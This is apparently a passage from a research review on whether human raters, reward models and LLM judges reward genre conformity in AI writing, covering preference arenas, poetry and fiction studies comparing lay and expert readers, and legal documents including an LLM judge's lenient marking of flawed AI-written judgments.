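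The ratio also describes a minority of votes. Prolific puts the gap between the two kinds of win at about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 and about 6 in 2026. If these are shares of all contests, a ratio near 2.5 means the two kinds together make up less than a quarter of them. Using every feature it could measure, Prolific predicted only about 66 per cent of participants' choices. Much of what decides a close vote therefore remains unknown.

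Prolific has a commercial interest as well, because it sells access to ordinary people and benefits from a finding that they have good taste. Sinha (2025) wrote in a product update for the company that leading AI labs had needed its experts to evaluate their models. But Prolific also published the flattery result, and warned that a reward model trained on all the votes together would learn a bonus for flattery more than twice its real size.

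The trend may matter more than the ratio. The share of contests decided on surface has risen from 6.6 per cent towards 9 per cent. Prolific thinks this is because models have become more alike in substance, so more contests are close and something else has to decide them, not because people have become easier to impress or models more flattering. In the toy formula from the first section, surface also decides more choices as the difference in function shrinks, even though raters give it no more credit than before. A small bias could therefore affect more choices as models improve.

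### The dispute over length

Other recent studies contradict HUMAINE's finding that longer answers don't win more often. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people also compared models, those that typically gave longer answers had higher ratings (correlation 0.78). Lists and bold text had larger effects than length when the analysis considered all three together. But the study covered only ten models, and the ones that wrote more may also have been better. HUMAINE is the more direct test because it compares individual answers and allows for the strength of the model.

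*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest tendency to favour longer answers in human preference data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) measured how much text features in general explain ratings. Model identity and answer position explained 19.5 per cent of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding seven measures of the text, including length, raised this to 22.6 per cent. Surface features could therefore matter, but they could not explain most of what people choose.

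Some of the disagreement probably comes from how often the two answers looked different. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), the two answers differed in structured formatting in 71 per cent of comparisons from general chatbot arenas, but in only 20 per cent of those in PRISM, which concentrates on questions about values. Length is also rarely just a surface feature. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of lawyers' choices, could not separate a bias towards length from a preference for the useful analysis that longer documents may contain.

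### Writing with the errors removed

None of these studies focuses on the kinds of writing where genre matters most. WritingPreferenceBench does, although it tests reward models and LLM judges instead of ordinary raters. It comes from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) and contains 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across 51 categories that include poems, advertising copy, product manuals and scripts. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers discarded outputs with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt, and rejected pairs that differed greatly in length.

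Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the text was creative and fit to publish, a 2 meant it was competent but predictable, and a 1 meant it was formulaic. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. A model gets a pair right when it picks the text the annotators preferred.

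Four standard reward models averaged 52.7 per cent and fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The best of a newer type of reward model, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, reached 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 per cent in Chinese.

Ying and colleagues conclude that standard reward models mostly learn to detect errors, and that judging style may require explicit reasoning. The first conclusion is plausible, with reservations. One standard model scored 62.6 per cent in English, well above chance on 1,200 pairs, but this is not visible in the average. Two others have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying mistake.

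The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker, and reasoning alone doesn't explain the one model's high score. The other two reasoning reward models scored between 50 and 63 per cent. In a later comparison on the English pairs, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 44.7 per cent for another such model. On writing in *RMGAP* (2026), a different benchmark, a standard reward model outscored one that generates a written verdict, by 67.7 per cent to 62.4 per cent.

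The texts were also not fully matched for length. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of that gap, and the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A model that only favoured longer texts might still have beaten chance, so some of the best model's success could come from favouring length.

The near-chance scores are, if anything, evidence against the idea that reward models favour genre markers. The annotators had marked formulaic writing down, so a reward model with a strong preference for formula would have chosen the rejected text most of the time and scored far below 50 per cent. The lowest average for a standard model in either language was 46.8. A model would score near 50 if it barely responded to whatever the annotators valued, or if it had several preferences that cancelled out. The benchmark also can't show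 that ordinary raters dislike formula, because the researchers trained these annotators to penalise it.

The annotators also didn't measure whether a text did its job. One prompt was to write a marketing email for a backpack, with a catchy subject line, an immersive story and a call to action. The annotators judged the emails as writing, and nobody sent them. For some genres, the scoring guide even includes genre markers in its criteria for quality, such as whether a résumé or proposal follows the conventional format for its type and whether a script has stage directions.

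Ying and colleagues suggest that LLM judges rely on superficial genre markers, because the same judge can do well on one genre and badly on another. They didn't count or vary any markers, so this is a guess. Judging by the percentages, some genres also seem to have had very few pairs, with about 23 for English scripts and about 11 for Chinese ones. But the errors on English scripts have a pattern that random guessing wouldn't produce. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50 per cent, so they mostly shared a preference for the scripts the annotators had rejected. On the Chinese scripts, 13 of the 14 scored above 50 per cent. A preference for stage directions and other script conventions might explain the English result, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the same judges mostly agreed with the annotators in Chinese.

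## Do general readers and trained writers want different things from poems and stories?

A taste for the outward features of a genre is much older than language models. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students unsigned poems and asked for written comments, which he published and analysed in *Practical Criticism* (1929). Without an author's name to guide them, the students often misread the poems and disagreed about which were good.

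Richards sorted their difficulties into ten kinds, two of which resemble genre-conformity bias. In a stock response, a familiar subject triggers a feeling the reader already had prepared, and the poem itself contributes little. A technical presupposition is a belief that poems must use a certain form, such as exact rhyme or regular metre. Richards thought readers who judged poems by such details were mistaking means for ends, and compared this to judging pianists by their hair.

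Most of the students were taking degrees in English, so some training in literature had not rid them of either habit. But Richards had no measure of a good poem besides his own judgment. When a student disliked a poem for its inexact rhymes, Richards could call that a poor reason, but he couldn't prove the student was missing anything. Later researchers have studied larger samples, but they face much the same problem.

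### Simple poems or rhyming poems?

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, philosophers at the University of Pittsburgh, studied how people respond to poems by ChatGPT. In one experiment, 1,634 people with no expertise in poetry each read five poems by famous poets and five that ChatGPT had written in famous poets' styles, and guessed whether a human or AI had written each. They were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and were more likely to think a poem was written by a human if it was by ChatGPT. In another experiment, people rated poems on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and gave the AI poems higher ratings.

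Marginal Revolution's blog post about these experiments, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), reproduces Porter and Machery's explanation that non-experts like the AI poems more because the poems are simpler and easier to understand, and that they mistake the complexity of human poems for a machine's incoherence. Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* suggests instead that rhyme may have tilted the ratings towards ChatGPT, because readers recognise it easily and it was the only distinct formal element among the characteristics on which the AI poems did better. This is plausible, since *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) found that poems by GPT models rely much more than human poems on rhyme, four-line stanzas and iambic metre.

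A reader who prefers a poem because they can follow it and feel its mood is rewarding it for doing its job, at least for them. If they prefer it because rhyme makes it sound like a proper poem, they may be showing genre-conformity bias, though not if they simply enjoy rhyme, since pleasure is part of a poem's job. Porter and Machery's results can't separate these two reasons because the AI poems were probably both simpler and more heavily rhymed. Rewriting the AI poems without rhyme, but with the same plain sense, would help separate the two reasons. The choice of poets also matters because they included Shakespeare, whose English is hard for many modern readers whatever the form.

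The AI poems probably didn't win on skill. According to Berens, in *Can you only GenAI your way to the middle?*, they came from ChatGPT 3.5, which was no longer a strong model even in 2024. Davis (2024) judges them harshly in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Marginal Revolution replies to this kind of criticism that people's poor taste does little to weaken the result. That is right for anyone who trains models on ratings, because a reward model learns the raters' taste, good or bad.

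### Two clusters of readers

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to find out what different readers value. They combined five existing datasets in which 101 people had rated 1,471 short stories and film synopses written by humans and language models. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, predictability and how much the emotional tone varied. They then trained a separate model for each reader to predict which of two texts that reader had scored higher. The features that helped most with the prediction became the reader's profile. Finally, they used an algorithm to sort the profiles into two clusters without using information about who was an expert.

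The clusters matched expertise fairly well. Most readers from the two lay datasets fell into one cluster, and most critics and professional writers fell into the other. Ten creative writing students, who had judged 65 versions of the same fight scene, were split between the two.

The profiles of the mostly lay cluster gave more weight to sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and ease of reading. In one lay dataset, the AI synopses that readers tended to prefer had longer, more elaborate sentences but fewer long words. The profiles of the mostly expert cluster gave more weight to the spread of themes, variation in sentence length, the variety of rhetorical devices and emotional tone. The human stories these readers favoured were less cheerful than the AI ones and varied more in feeling, and their neighbouring sentences were less alike. Predictability mattered about equally in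 both clusters, so this study gives no reason to think that typicality bias is limited to lay readers.

Readers preferred the AI text in 57.6 per cent of comparisons in one lay dataset, 23.0 per cent in the students' dataset, and 13.1 and 2.2 per cent in the two expert datasets. These differences may not be due to training, because the groups read different things. The lay readers compared 80-word film synopses from a small language model with synopses by ordinary writers. The experts in the 2.2 per cent dataset compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, which lay readers might well have preferred too.

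The same problem affects the clusters. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the texts that person read, so two people with identical tastes could get different profiles if they read different datasets. The vocabulary score also looks faulty. It can't be negative under the formula Marco and colleagues give, yet it averages −646 for the human synopses in the lay dataset and −239 for the AI ones. The claim that lay readers like a rich vocabulary therefore has little support. Marco and colleagues reasonably conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification, but their data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the readers rather than from what they read.

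### The same passages for both groups

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gave lay and expert judges the same texts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from US master's programmes in creative writing, who also wrote the human texts. For each one, they imitated one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or David Foster Wallace, in 200 to 450 words. They worked from 20 samples of the author's writing, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

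The judges then compared a human passage with an AI passage on the same content, without knowing that AI had written one of them. Three experts and five lay judges read each pair, and the majority in each group decided the result. The experts preferred the human writing for its quality in 82.7 per cent of 150 pairs. The 131 lay judges preferred it in 44.0 per cent, which is too close to half to count as a clear preference. According to the paper's abstract, however, lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing".

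For the next test, Chakrabarty and Dhillon bought the books of 30 of the living authors and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on each author's works. Both groups now preferred the AI passages, the experts in 62.2 per cent of 90 pairs and the lay judges in 68.9 per cent. When asked which passage was closer to the author's own style, the experts chose the AI passage in 81.1 per cent of pairs and the lay judges in 80.0 per cent.

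*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, whose 516 general readers appeared earlier, is not an independent replication. Its expert judgments are almost certainly the same ones, because the number of experts, the 50 authors, the 240 pairs and the figures for agreement among the experts all match. It adds many more lay readers, with 19 or 21 for each pair. It mentions an earlier, smaller lay sample but doesn't say whether the 516 include those 131 people.

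The larger study also gives results for individual judgments, which are more informative than majority votes.

| Source of the AI passage | Experts choosing it for quality | Lay readers choosing it for quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

Majority voting made the experts look more united than they were. Across the three prompted models, about 73 per cent of the experts' individual judgments favoured the human passage, compared with 82.7 per cent of the majority votes. Their preference for human writing came mostly from comparisons with GPT-4o and Gemini. Claude's passages did almost as well as the human ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

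In the larger study, lay readers chose the AI passage about 57 per cent of the time, a weaker preference than the odds ratio of 1.82 given earlier might suggest. The researchers entered every comparison twice, once for each passage, so 1.82 is the square of the ordinary odds, which are about 1.35 to 1. In the smaller study, majority votes favoured the AI in 56 per cent of pairs. The two studies therefore agree about lay readers, but only the larger one had enough judgments to distinguish the preference from chance. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* also cites a *New York Times* quiz of more than 86,000 people, 54 per cent of whom preferred the AI text.

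Only GPT-4o went through both stages, so its two rows show the effect of fine-tuning best, although the prompted passages cover 20 more authors. After the model was fine-tuned on novels, the experts' share rose from 19 to 58 per cent, while the lay readers' share rose only from 62 to 70. The gap between the groups shrank from 43 points to 12, so much of their disagreement was over the way GPT-4o writes by default.

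### What the judges wrote

Each judge had to explain their choices in a few sentences. The lay judges often wrote that a passage flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. They called writing "moving" or "powerful" without saying what made it so. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, whose own sentences are famously long.

The experts wrote more than the general readers, averaging 126 words compared with 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what a character's observations revealed, and whether an image suited the scene. They disliked prose that explained what the action had already shown. They tended to notice the same things. Two experts who read an imitation of Annie Ernaux both faulted one passage for explaining too much and praised a line in the competing passage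 about a narrator who doesn't know what yogurt is.

Some of these comments are about something very like a genre marker. In GPT-4o's imitation of Tony Tulathimutte, a man comes out to his family and friends by email. The passage compares possible subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three experts preferred the human version and objected to one or both comparisons. One also asked, of a phrase about imagined reactions, "Why would technicolor unspool?" Similes like these make a passage sound literary without helping the reader picture the man at his computer. But the experts didn't object to all literary-sounding prose. One liked the repeated phrasing in a fine-tuned imitation of Marilynne Robinson, which a lay judge praised as "very poetic".

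The written reasons may exaggerate the difference between the groups. The quality question listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as things to consider, so a lay judge who wrote that a passage "flows well" may have been repeating the instructions. The experts also earned $75 for judging ten pairs, while the lay readers in the larger study earned about $15 an hour. People with more time and better pay will probably quote more lines, whatever their training.

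Some experts also recognised that they might have judged passages as lay readers do. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the experts and told them which of their preferred passages were by AI. One said they had been looking mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another said readers sometimes respond better to writing that seems smoother at first glance, especially in short pieces without context. Both may have been making excuses for an embarrassing choice, but their remarks describe how an expert could make this kind of judgment.

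### Noise and a shared lean

The agreement scores given earlier for the larger study, 0.08 for lay readers and 0.41 for experts, are kappa statistics. Two lay readers picked the same passage about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent expected by chance. Two experts did so about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent expected by chance.

The lay readers' choices were very noisy, but on average they leaned slightly towards the AI passages. Pure guessing would have split the choices evenly, and a 57 per cent share over 2,850 judgments is too far from even to be an accident. A low kappa doesn't rule out this bias, because kappa only measures whether readers agree about particular pairs. If every lay reader leaned towards AI prose by the same amount on every pair and otherwise guessed, kappa would be zero even though they all shared the bias.

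As with typicality bias, training could enlarge this small preference. If readers choose one kind of text 57 per cent of the time, its reward is about 0.3 points higher. Under the ideal conditions of the earlier derivation, with β at 0.1, the odds of writing that kind of text would rise about twentyfold. Collecting more lay judgments would remove the noise but not the preference. At the rates in this study, experts would have to supply about a quarter of the judgments before the combined data stopped favouring the AI passages.

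None of this shows that lay readers preferred the AI passages for their genre markers. Developers normally compare two AI outputs, so they need to know which features of AI prose attracted lay readers, and the study only partly answers that. The researchers had a language model list the clichés in each passage and kept those that two researchers independently accepted. They also ran the passages through an AI detector. Passages that the detector rated as more likely to be AI-written did worse with experts, and clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that effect. Lay readers didn't mark such passages down. However, the detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score indicated little more than whether a person or an AI had written the passage. The finding about clichés is more useful, but it leaves most of the experts' dislike unexplained.

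Low agreement can reflect diverse tastes rather than noise, and the researchers attribute it to taste. If half the readers loved long sentences and the other half hated them, kappa would be low even though every choice was sincere and stable. Showing people the same pairs again a few weeks later would help to distinguish taste from guessing, because readers with definite tastes should mostly repeat their choices, unlike readers who were guessing.

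### Imitation as a test of conformity

When the task is to imitate an author, judges of style have to look for conformity, since a passage sounds like Han Kang by having the features of her writing. The style judgments in these studies therefore can't reveal a bias towards conforming text. The quality judgments are better evidence, because the judges saw only the two passages, without the author's original, and had to choose the better-written one.

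Readers' judgments of how well a passage matched an author's style sometimes differed from their judgments of its quality. Across both groups of readers, fine-tuned AI imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro won 94 per cent of comparisons on style but only 49 per cent on quality. Imitations of Tulathimutte won just 18 per cent on style but 56 per cent on quality.

The contest was also somewhat uneven. The fine-tuned models were trained on nearly everything an author had published, while the human writers had 20 excerpts. GPT-4o then corrected the fine-tuned passages for grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies, although the human writers had as much time as they wanted to revise their own. The human writers were also imitating another author's voice for $75 a passage. Their work is a fair standard for judging AI imitations, but it provides little evidence of how AI would compare with their own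 fiction or with the authors they imitated. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left out the authors' original passages because judges might have recognised them or found them online.

### Whose taste should count?

If the job of a poem or story is to please its readers, most readers can hardly be wrong about whether it succeeds, since the test is whether they enjoyed it. On this view, the experts' objections to tarot cards and noodles are the preferences of a small group, and a model that served most people would ignore them.

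The experts may agree because of their shared training, as two of them suggested in interviews, so their agreement doesn't refute this view. One said that students arrive at writing programmes having read the same books. Another compared the homogenising effect of AI with that of American writing programmes. The same doubt applies to WritingPreferenceBench, which also used trained annotators.

But the argument for lay taste holds only if the readers belong to the text's audience, and the 516 lay readers may not. They had to be college-educated people from Britain or the United States with perfect approval records on a research platform, none of which shows whether they read literary fiction. People who would never pick up Ottessa Moshfegh may not be good judges of whether a passage in her style works. The same goes for non-experts judging poetry and Shakespeare. A better panel would be people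 who buy this kind of book but have never studied how to write one.

The experiments were also too short to measure lasting enjoyment. A reader paid to choose between two short passages side by side will tend to favour whichever is easier to take in. That preference may be a good guide to a greeting card, but it is a worse guide to a novel, whose reader spends many hours with the same voice, or to a poem that someone may want to reread. A simile that seems vivid at first could be tiresome by the tenth page. The experts may be better at predicting this because they have read so much, but these studies didn't test whether they are.

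Averaging lay readers' votes is also a problem if their tastes are diverse, because the most popular passage may be one that many find acceptable but few would choose for themselves. A single model trained on the average would then serve few readers well. Asking users what they like would be a more natural response than replacing their votes with an expert's.

Which readers' preferences a developer should train for depends on the request. Someone who wants a birthday poem for an aunt probably wants rhyme, and an expert's distaste for it doesn't matter. Someone who wants help with a short story they hope to publish needs a model that can anticipate an editor's objections. A reward model trained on pooled lay votes would reward the same qualities in both cases.

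### Learning from writers' corrections

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu tried a different way to build expert taste into a reward model. For the 2025 paper *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?*, they asked 18 professional writers to edit about a thousand paragraphs written by language models. The writers cut clichés, purple prose and needless explanation, repaired clumsy sentences and replaced vague statements with specific ones. In a second paper that year, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, the same researchers trained reward models on the edits, treating each edited paragraph as better than the original.

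A reward model can learn more from an expert's edit than from an expert's preference between two separate passages. Separate passages may differ in plot, length, tone and many other ways, and the preference doesn't show which differences mattered. An editor who cuts the spaghetti noodle keeps the man, the email and his disappointment, so the two versions differ mainly in what the editor objected to, much as in the marker-changing experiments described earlier.

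The researchers tested the method on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five datasets. Most of the existing language models did little better than guessing, while the best reward model trained on edits agreed with the judgments 74 per cent of the time. They also had a language model write several revisions of a draft and used the reward model to choose among them. Nine experienced writers preferred the chosen version 66 per cent of the time, and 72.2 per cent of the time when the reward model scored it more than a point higher.

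That is an improvement by the standards of experienced writers, but it doesn't settle whose standards to use. Professional writers supplied the corrections and experienced writers judged the results, so the test shows that the method teaches a model some writers' taste and that other writers approve of the output. Lay readers might not notice the difference, and some might prefer the versions with the similes.

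The method also suits prose better than poetry. An editor can usually improve a paragraph by changing a few phrases, but a banal poem may have no phrase worth keeping. Even in prose, corrections to single paragraphs can't teach a model that the whole story is dull. If developers train a model heavily on such a reward, it might learn to treat restraint as a marker of good writing, and produce the plain, specific, unexplained sentences admired in writing programmes even when the story implies nothing beyond them.

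## Can a legal document score well because it sounds legal?

A legal memo has a clearer job than a poem. Its author must find the law that governs the question, apply it to the client's facts and reach a conclusion the client can use. A judge does the same work when writing a judgment, and the judge's conclusion binds the parties.

Citations make a document sound legal, but readers also need them to know which law the author relied on. Correct and incorrect citations look alike, so a rater can tell them apart only by knowing the law or looking it up.

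### Three judgments, marked twice

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports how three language models did on the 2025 exam for seats on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Applicants have two hours to write a judgment on an unfamiliar case. They need at least 50 points out of 100, and a single cardinal error disqualifies them.

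The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model. They could search statutes, a legal commentary and past rulings, while the human candidates worked from memory. The researchers submitted the models' judgments uncorrected to the exam's official jury for marking, then had GPT-4o mark the same judgments. GPT-4o's instructions included criteria and maximum points from the examination committee's documents, as well as the correct answers to the case.

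In each cell below, the jury's mark comes first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18, 15 | 10, 18 | 1, 15 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5, 27 | 8, 27 | 4, 25 |
| Wording of the ruling | 10 | 7, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 9 |
| Legal language | 5 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 0, 4 |
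| Vocabulary, clarity and general style | 5 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Total | 100 | 37, 88 | 30, 90 | 8, 85 |

The jury gave all three judgments failing scores, while GPT-4o scored all three far above the pass mark. Their totals for GPT-4.1's judgment differ by 51 points, 50 of which come from legal provisions and the analysis of the facts. They gave the language of that judgment almost the same score.

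The case was about an incomplete document in a company's bid. According to the official answers, the public body should have asked the company for the missing pages under Article 107(2) of the procurement law, so the company's appeal should succeed. Bielik relied instead on Article 107(3), which concerns when a bidder may not add to its documents. GPT-4o noticed this, called it "a minor discrepancy" and still gave 28 points out of 30. It had the right answer in its instructions but did not treat the wrong paragraph as a serious error. In Claude's judgment, the jury found citations of articles that don't exist, but GPT-4o described the provisions as "correctly referenced".

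GPT-4o does not seem to have rewarded the judgments for sounding legal, given the marks it gave Bielik's. The jury said that Bielik's text lacked a complete header and signatures, resembled a draft outline and did not use legal terminology. A judge swayed by genre markers should have put it well below the other two, but GPT-4o gave it 15 points out of 20 for construction and 4 out of 5 for legal language, and its total was only five points below the highest. GPT-4o seems to have marked all three judgments generously. The study shows that an LLM judge can miss legal errors, much as LLM judges of code can accept a wrong program, but it does not show that legal style raised the marks.

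The jury's reaction is better evidence about style. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments at first seemed legally valid even to the jury, and that only closer reading revealed the faulty reasoning. One member said of GPT-4.1's judgment that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully." That judgment cited irrelevant rulings and raised a legal problem that the case did not contain. Nobody scored these first impressions, so their strength is unknown. But the jury members were specialists in the law at issue, and a rater with only a minute for each comparison might never get past the first impression.

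Form also affected the jury's final ranking. Claude's judgment reached a largely correct outcome for bad reasons, while GPT-4.1's outcome was flawed. GPT-4.1 still finished seven points ahead, because it led by ten points on construction and the wording of the ruling and trailed by three on the facts. This may not be bias, because much of a judgment's form has a legal purpose. A judgment has to name the right panel, carry signatures and tell the parties exactly what to do. The same marks would be harder to defend for a memo, whose reader mostly needs the right answer.

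The test used one case, three models from 2025 and one LLM judge, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other exams or newer models. GPT-4o did not mark any judgments by human candidates, so it is unclear whether it would have scored a good one higher. The jury knew that AI had written the texts. Its members said this did not affect their marks because the texts were so much worse than human ones, but that is hard to reconcile with their favourable first impression. Even if the jury marked harshly, that would not explain the nonexistent articles in the texts.

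### Advice from an unnamed source

The jury could correct its first impression because its members knew procurement law, but people who ask a chatbot about a parking ticket usually lack such legal knowledge. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) studied how willing laypeople are to act on legal advice. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on posts to a British online forum. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and three UK lawyers each answered the questions in their own field. Participants read nine answers from each source and rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on them.

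When the source was hidden, 50 participants gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A second experiment with 78 new participants found a smaller difference in the same direction, 7.08 against 6.82. Another 50 participants, who knew who had written each answer, rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30, so knowing that a lawyer had written the advice apparently made up for whatever the text lacked. A further 110 people tried to tell the sources apart and did only slightly better than chance. Given one answer from each source, they would have identified the lawyer's about 59 per cent of the time.

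The researchers did not measure whether the advice was correct, so the preference alone is not evidence of bias, but some of the published examples are worrying. One question concerned a ticket issued under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law", a garbled name. ChatGPT repeated the name and explained what the supposed section prohibited, without first trying to identify the governing law. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained what that section covers and how large the fine could be.

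A council had told another person to replace a planned metal fence with a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised complying and cited section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act, but that section covers agreements between developers and councils. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build. The published averages don't show how participants rated these answers.

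Two usual explanations for such preferences, length and ease of reading, don't fit here. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to 170. They were also harder to read, scoring 72 to the lawyers' 57 on Lix, an index based on long words and long sentences. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. This would be close to genre-conformity bias, since people expect legal advice to be difficult.

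Other, more innocent explanations are possible. The lawyers were unpaid, unused to answering in a single paragraph and inclined to set out both sides, while someone with a dispute to settle may reasonably prefer a firm recommendation. Three lawyers are also too few to separate the profession's style from personal habits. To test the explanation about complexity, researchers would need to compare simple and difficult versions of the same advice.

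Lay readers may even have been right to prefer the AI. In a legal research benchmark by Vals AI (2025), an evaluation company, AI tools scored above a lawyer baseline on three quarters of the questions. The tools averaged 80 per cent for accuracy and the lawyers 71 per cent, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025), although the lawyers did better in four of the ten question types. Experts can share the preference for AI. In a study reported by Stanford University (2026), 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 blind comparisons and strongly preferred AI answers to those of other professors. They also marked the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often than the professors' answers.

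That result counts against treating any preference for AI legal text as a layperson's mistake. But it covers a narrow task, since the professors in University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) judged short answers to 40 questions typical of a contracts course. An expert can check such an answer from memory more easily than a judgment that depends on a case file. Lawyers' preferences don't purely measure correctness either, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench may have been rewarding length.

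*Large language models in cryptocurrency securities cases* tested another kind of lay reader, mock jurors, on complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) written by ChatGPT and by lawyers. Jurors found the allegations proven in 80 per cent of ChatGPT's complaints and 88 per cent of the lawyers', and statistical tests found no link between who wrote a complaint and what the jurors decided. Both kinds of complaint could convince jurors even in cases that ended in dismissal, so lay readers evidently can't judge a claim's legal merit from the complaint alone. But a complaint presents one side's story and is partly meant to convince people, so the jurors were not necessarily responding to legal style.

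### Who likes legalese?

The cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson have run an experiment on contracts that holds the content fixed and varies the legal style. They studied center-embedding in particular, which means putting one clause in the middle of another, as in "The tenant, if the landlord, having received notice, agrees, may keep a dog." "The tenant may keep a dog if the landlord agrees after receiving notice" has the same content without the interruptions.

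Legalese is useful for testing genre-conformity bias because a rater with that bias should prefer it to a plain version of the document, while a rater biased toward easy reading should prefer the plain version.

In a 2023 study, the researchers first tested how well more than 100 lawyers understood and remembered contract extracts. The lawyers recalled about 45 per cent of the legalese and more than 50 per cent of the plain versions, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*. In an earlier study, people without legal training recalled about 38 per cent of the legalese and 45 to 50 per cent of the plain text. Part of a contract's job is to be remembered, and the plain versions did that better for both groups.

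A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the documents. They judged the plain versions better in quality and just as enforceable, thought clients would be more likely to agree to them, and said they would be more likely to hire whoever wrote them. This counts against the idea that lawyers write legalese to impress one another. It is also the reverse of genre-conformity bias, because these experts marked a document down for legalese that got in the way of its purpose.

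Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, thinks the result makes lawyers look better than they should. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, he objects that the legalese was exaggerated. One extract used the word "scienter", which he found in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence". By his standards, the "simple" version was ordinary legalese. The extract also left out familiar phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which some lawyers would be reluctant to give up because they believe the words have legal effects. Adams adds that since both versions meant the same thing, the answer to whether they were equally enforceable was obvious.

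The last point matters less here, because a biased rater might well have thought the grander version more binding. The first is more serious, because lawyers who reject an absurd amount of legalese might still prefer a moderate amount to none, and language models are likely to write moderate legalese. The experiment shows that experts do not always prefer more legalese, but it cannot show how they would rate truly plain contracts.

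Laypeople have firm ideas about how law should sound. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 200 Americans to write laws against crimes such as arson and drunk driving, and to write stories about people committing them. Center-embedding appeared in 48.1 per cent of the sentences in the laws, but only 5.8 per cent of those in the stories. To test whether legalese builds up through editing, the researchers had participants write half of the texts in two stages, adding details to a first draft. The editing made no significant difference.

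A story differs from a law in content as well as style, so a second experiment used a closer comparison. Eighty people wrote laws and also described laws as a tour guide would to foreign visitors. The rates were 54.6 per cent for the laws and 25.7 per cent for the descriptions. The researchers' explanation, which they call the magic spell hypothesis, is that people use unusual language to signal that a text has the power to change things. In a pilot experiment, people rhymed in 58.8 per cent of sentences when they wrote magic spells and in 1.8 per cent when they described an event involving a spell.

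Some of the difference between the tour guides and the laws could come from writers trying to be clear in one task and exact in the other. Someone writing for tourists has a reason to use simple sentences, while someone writing a law may pack every condition into one sentence to avoid loopholes. Adams also complains, in Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, that center-embedding amounts to little more than having long sentences. Still, the writers given the legal task produced legalese with no old contract to copy and no colleagues to impress.

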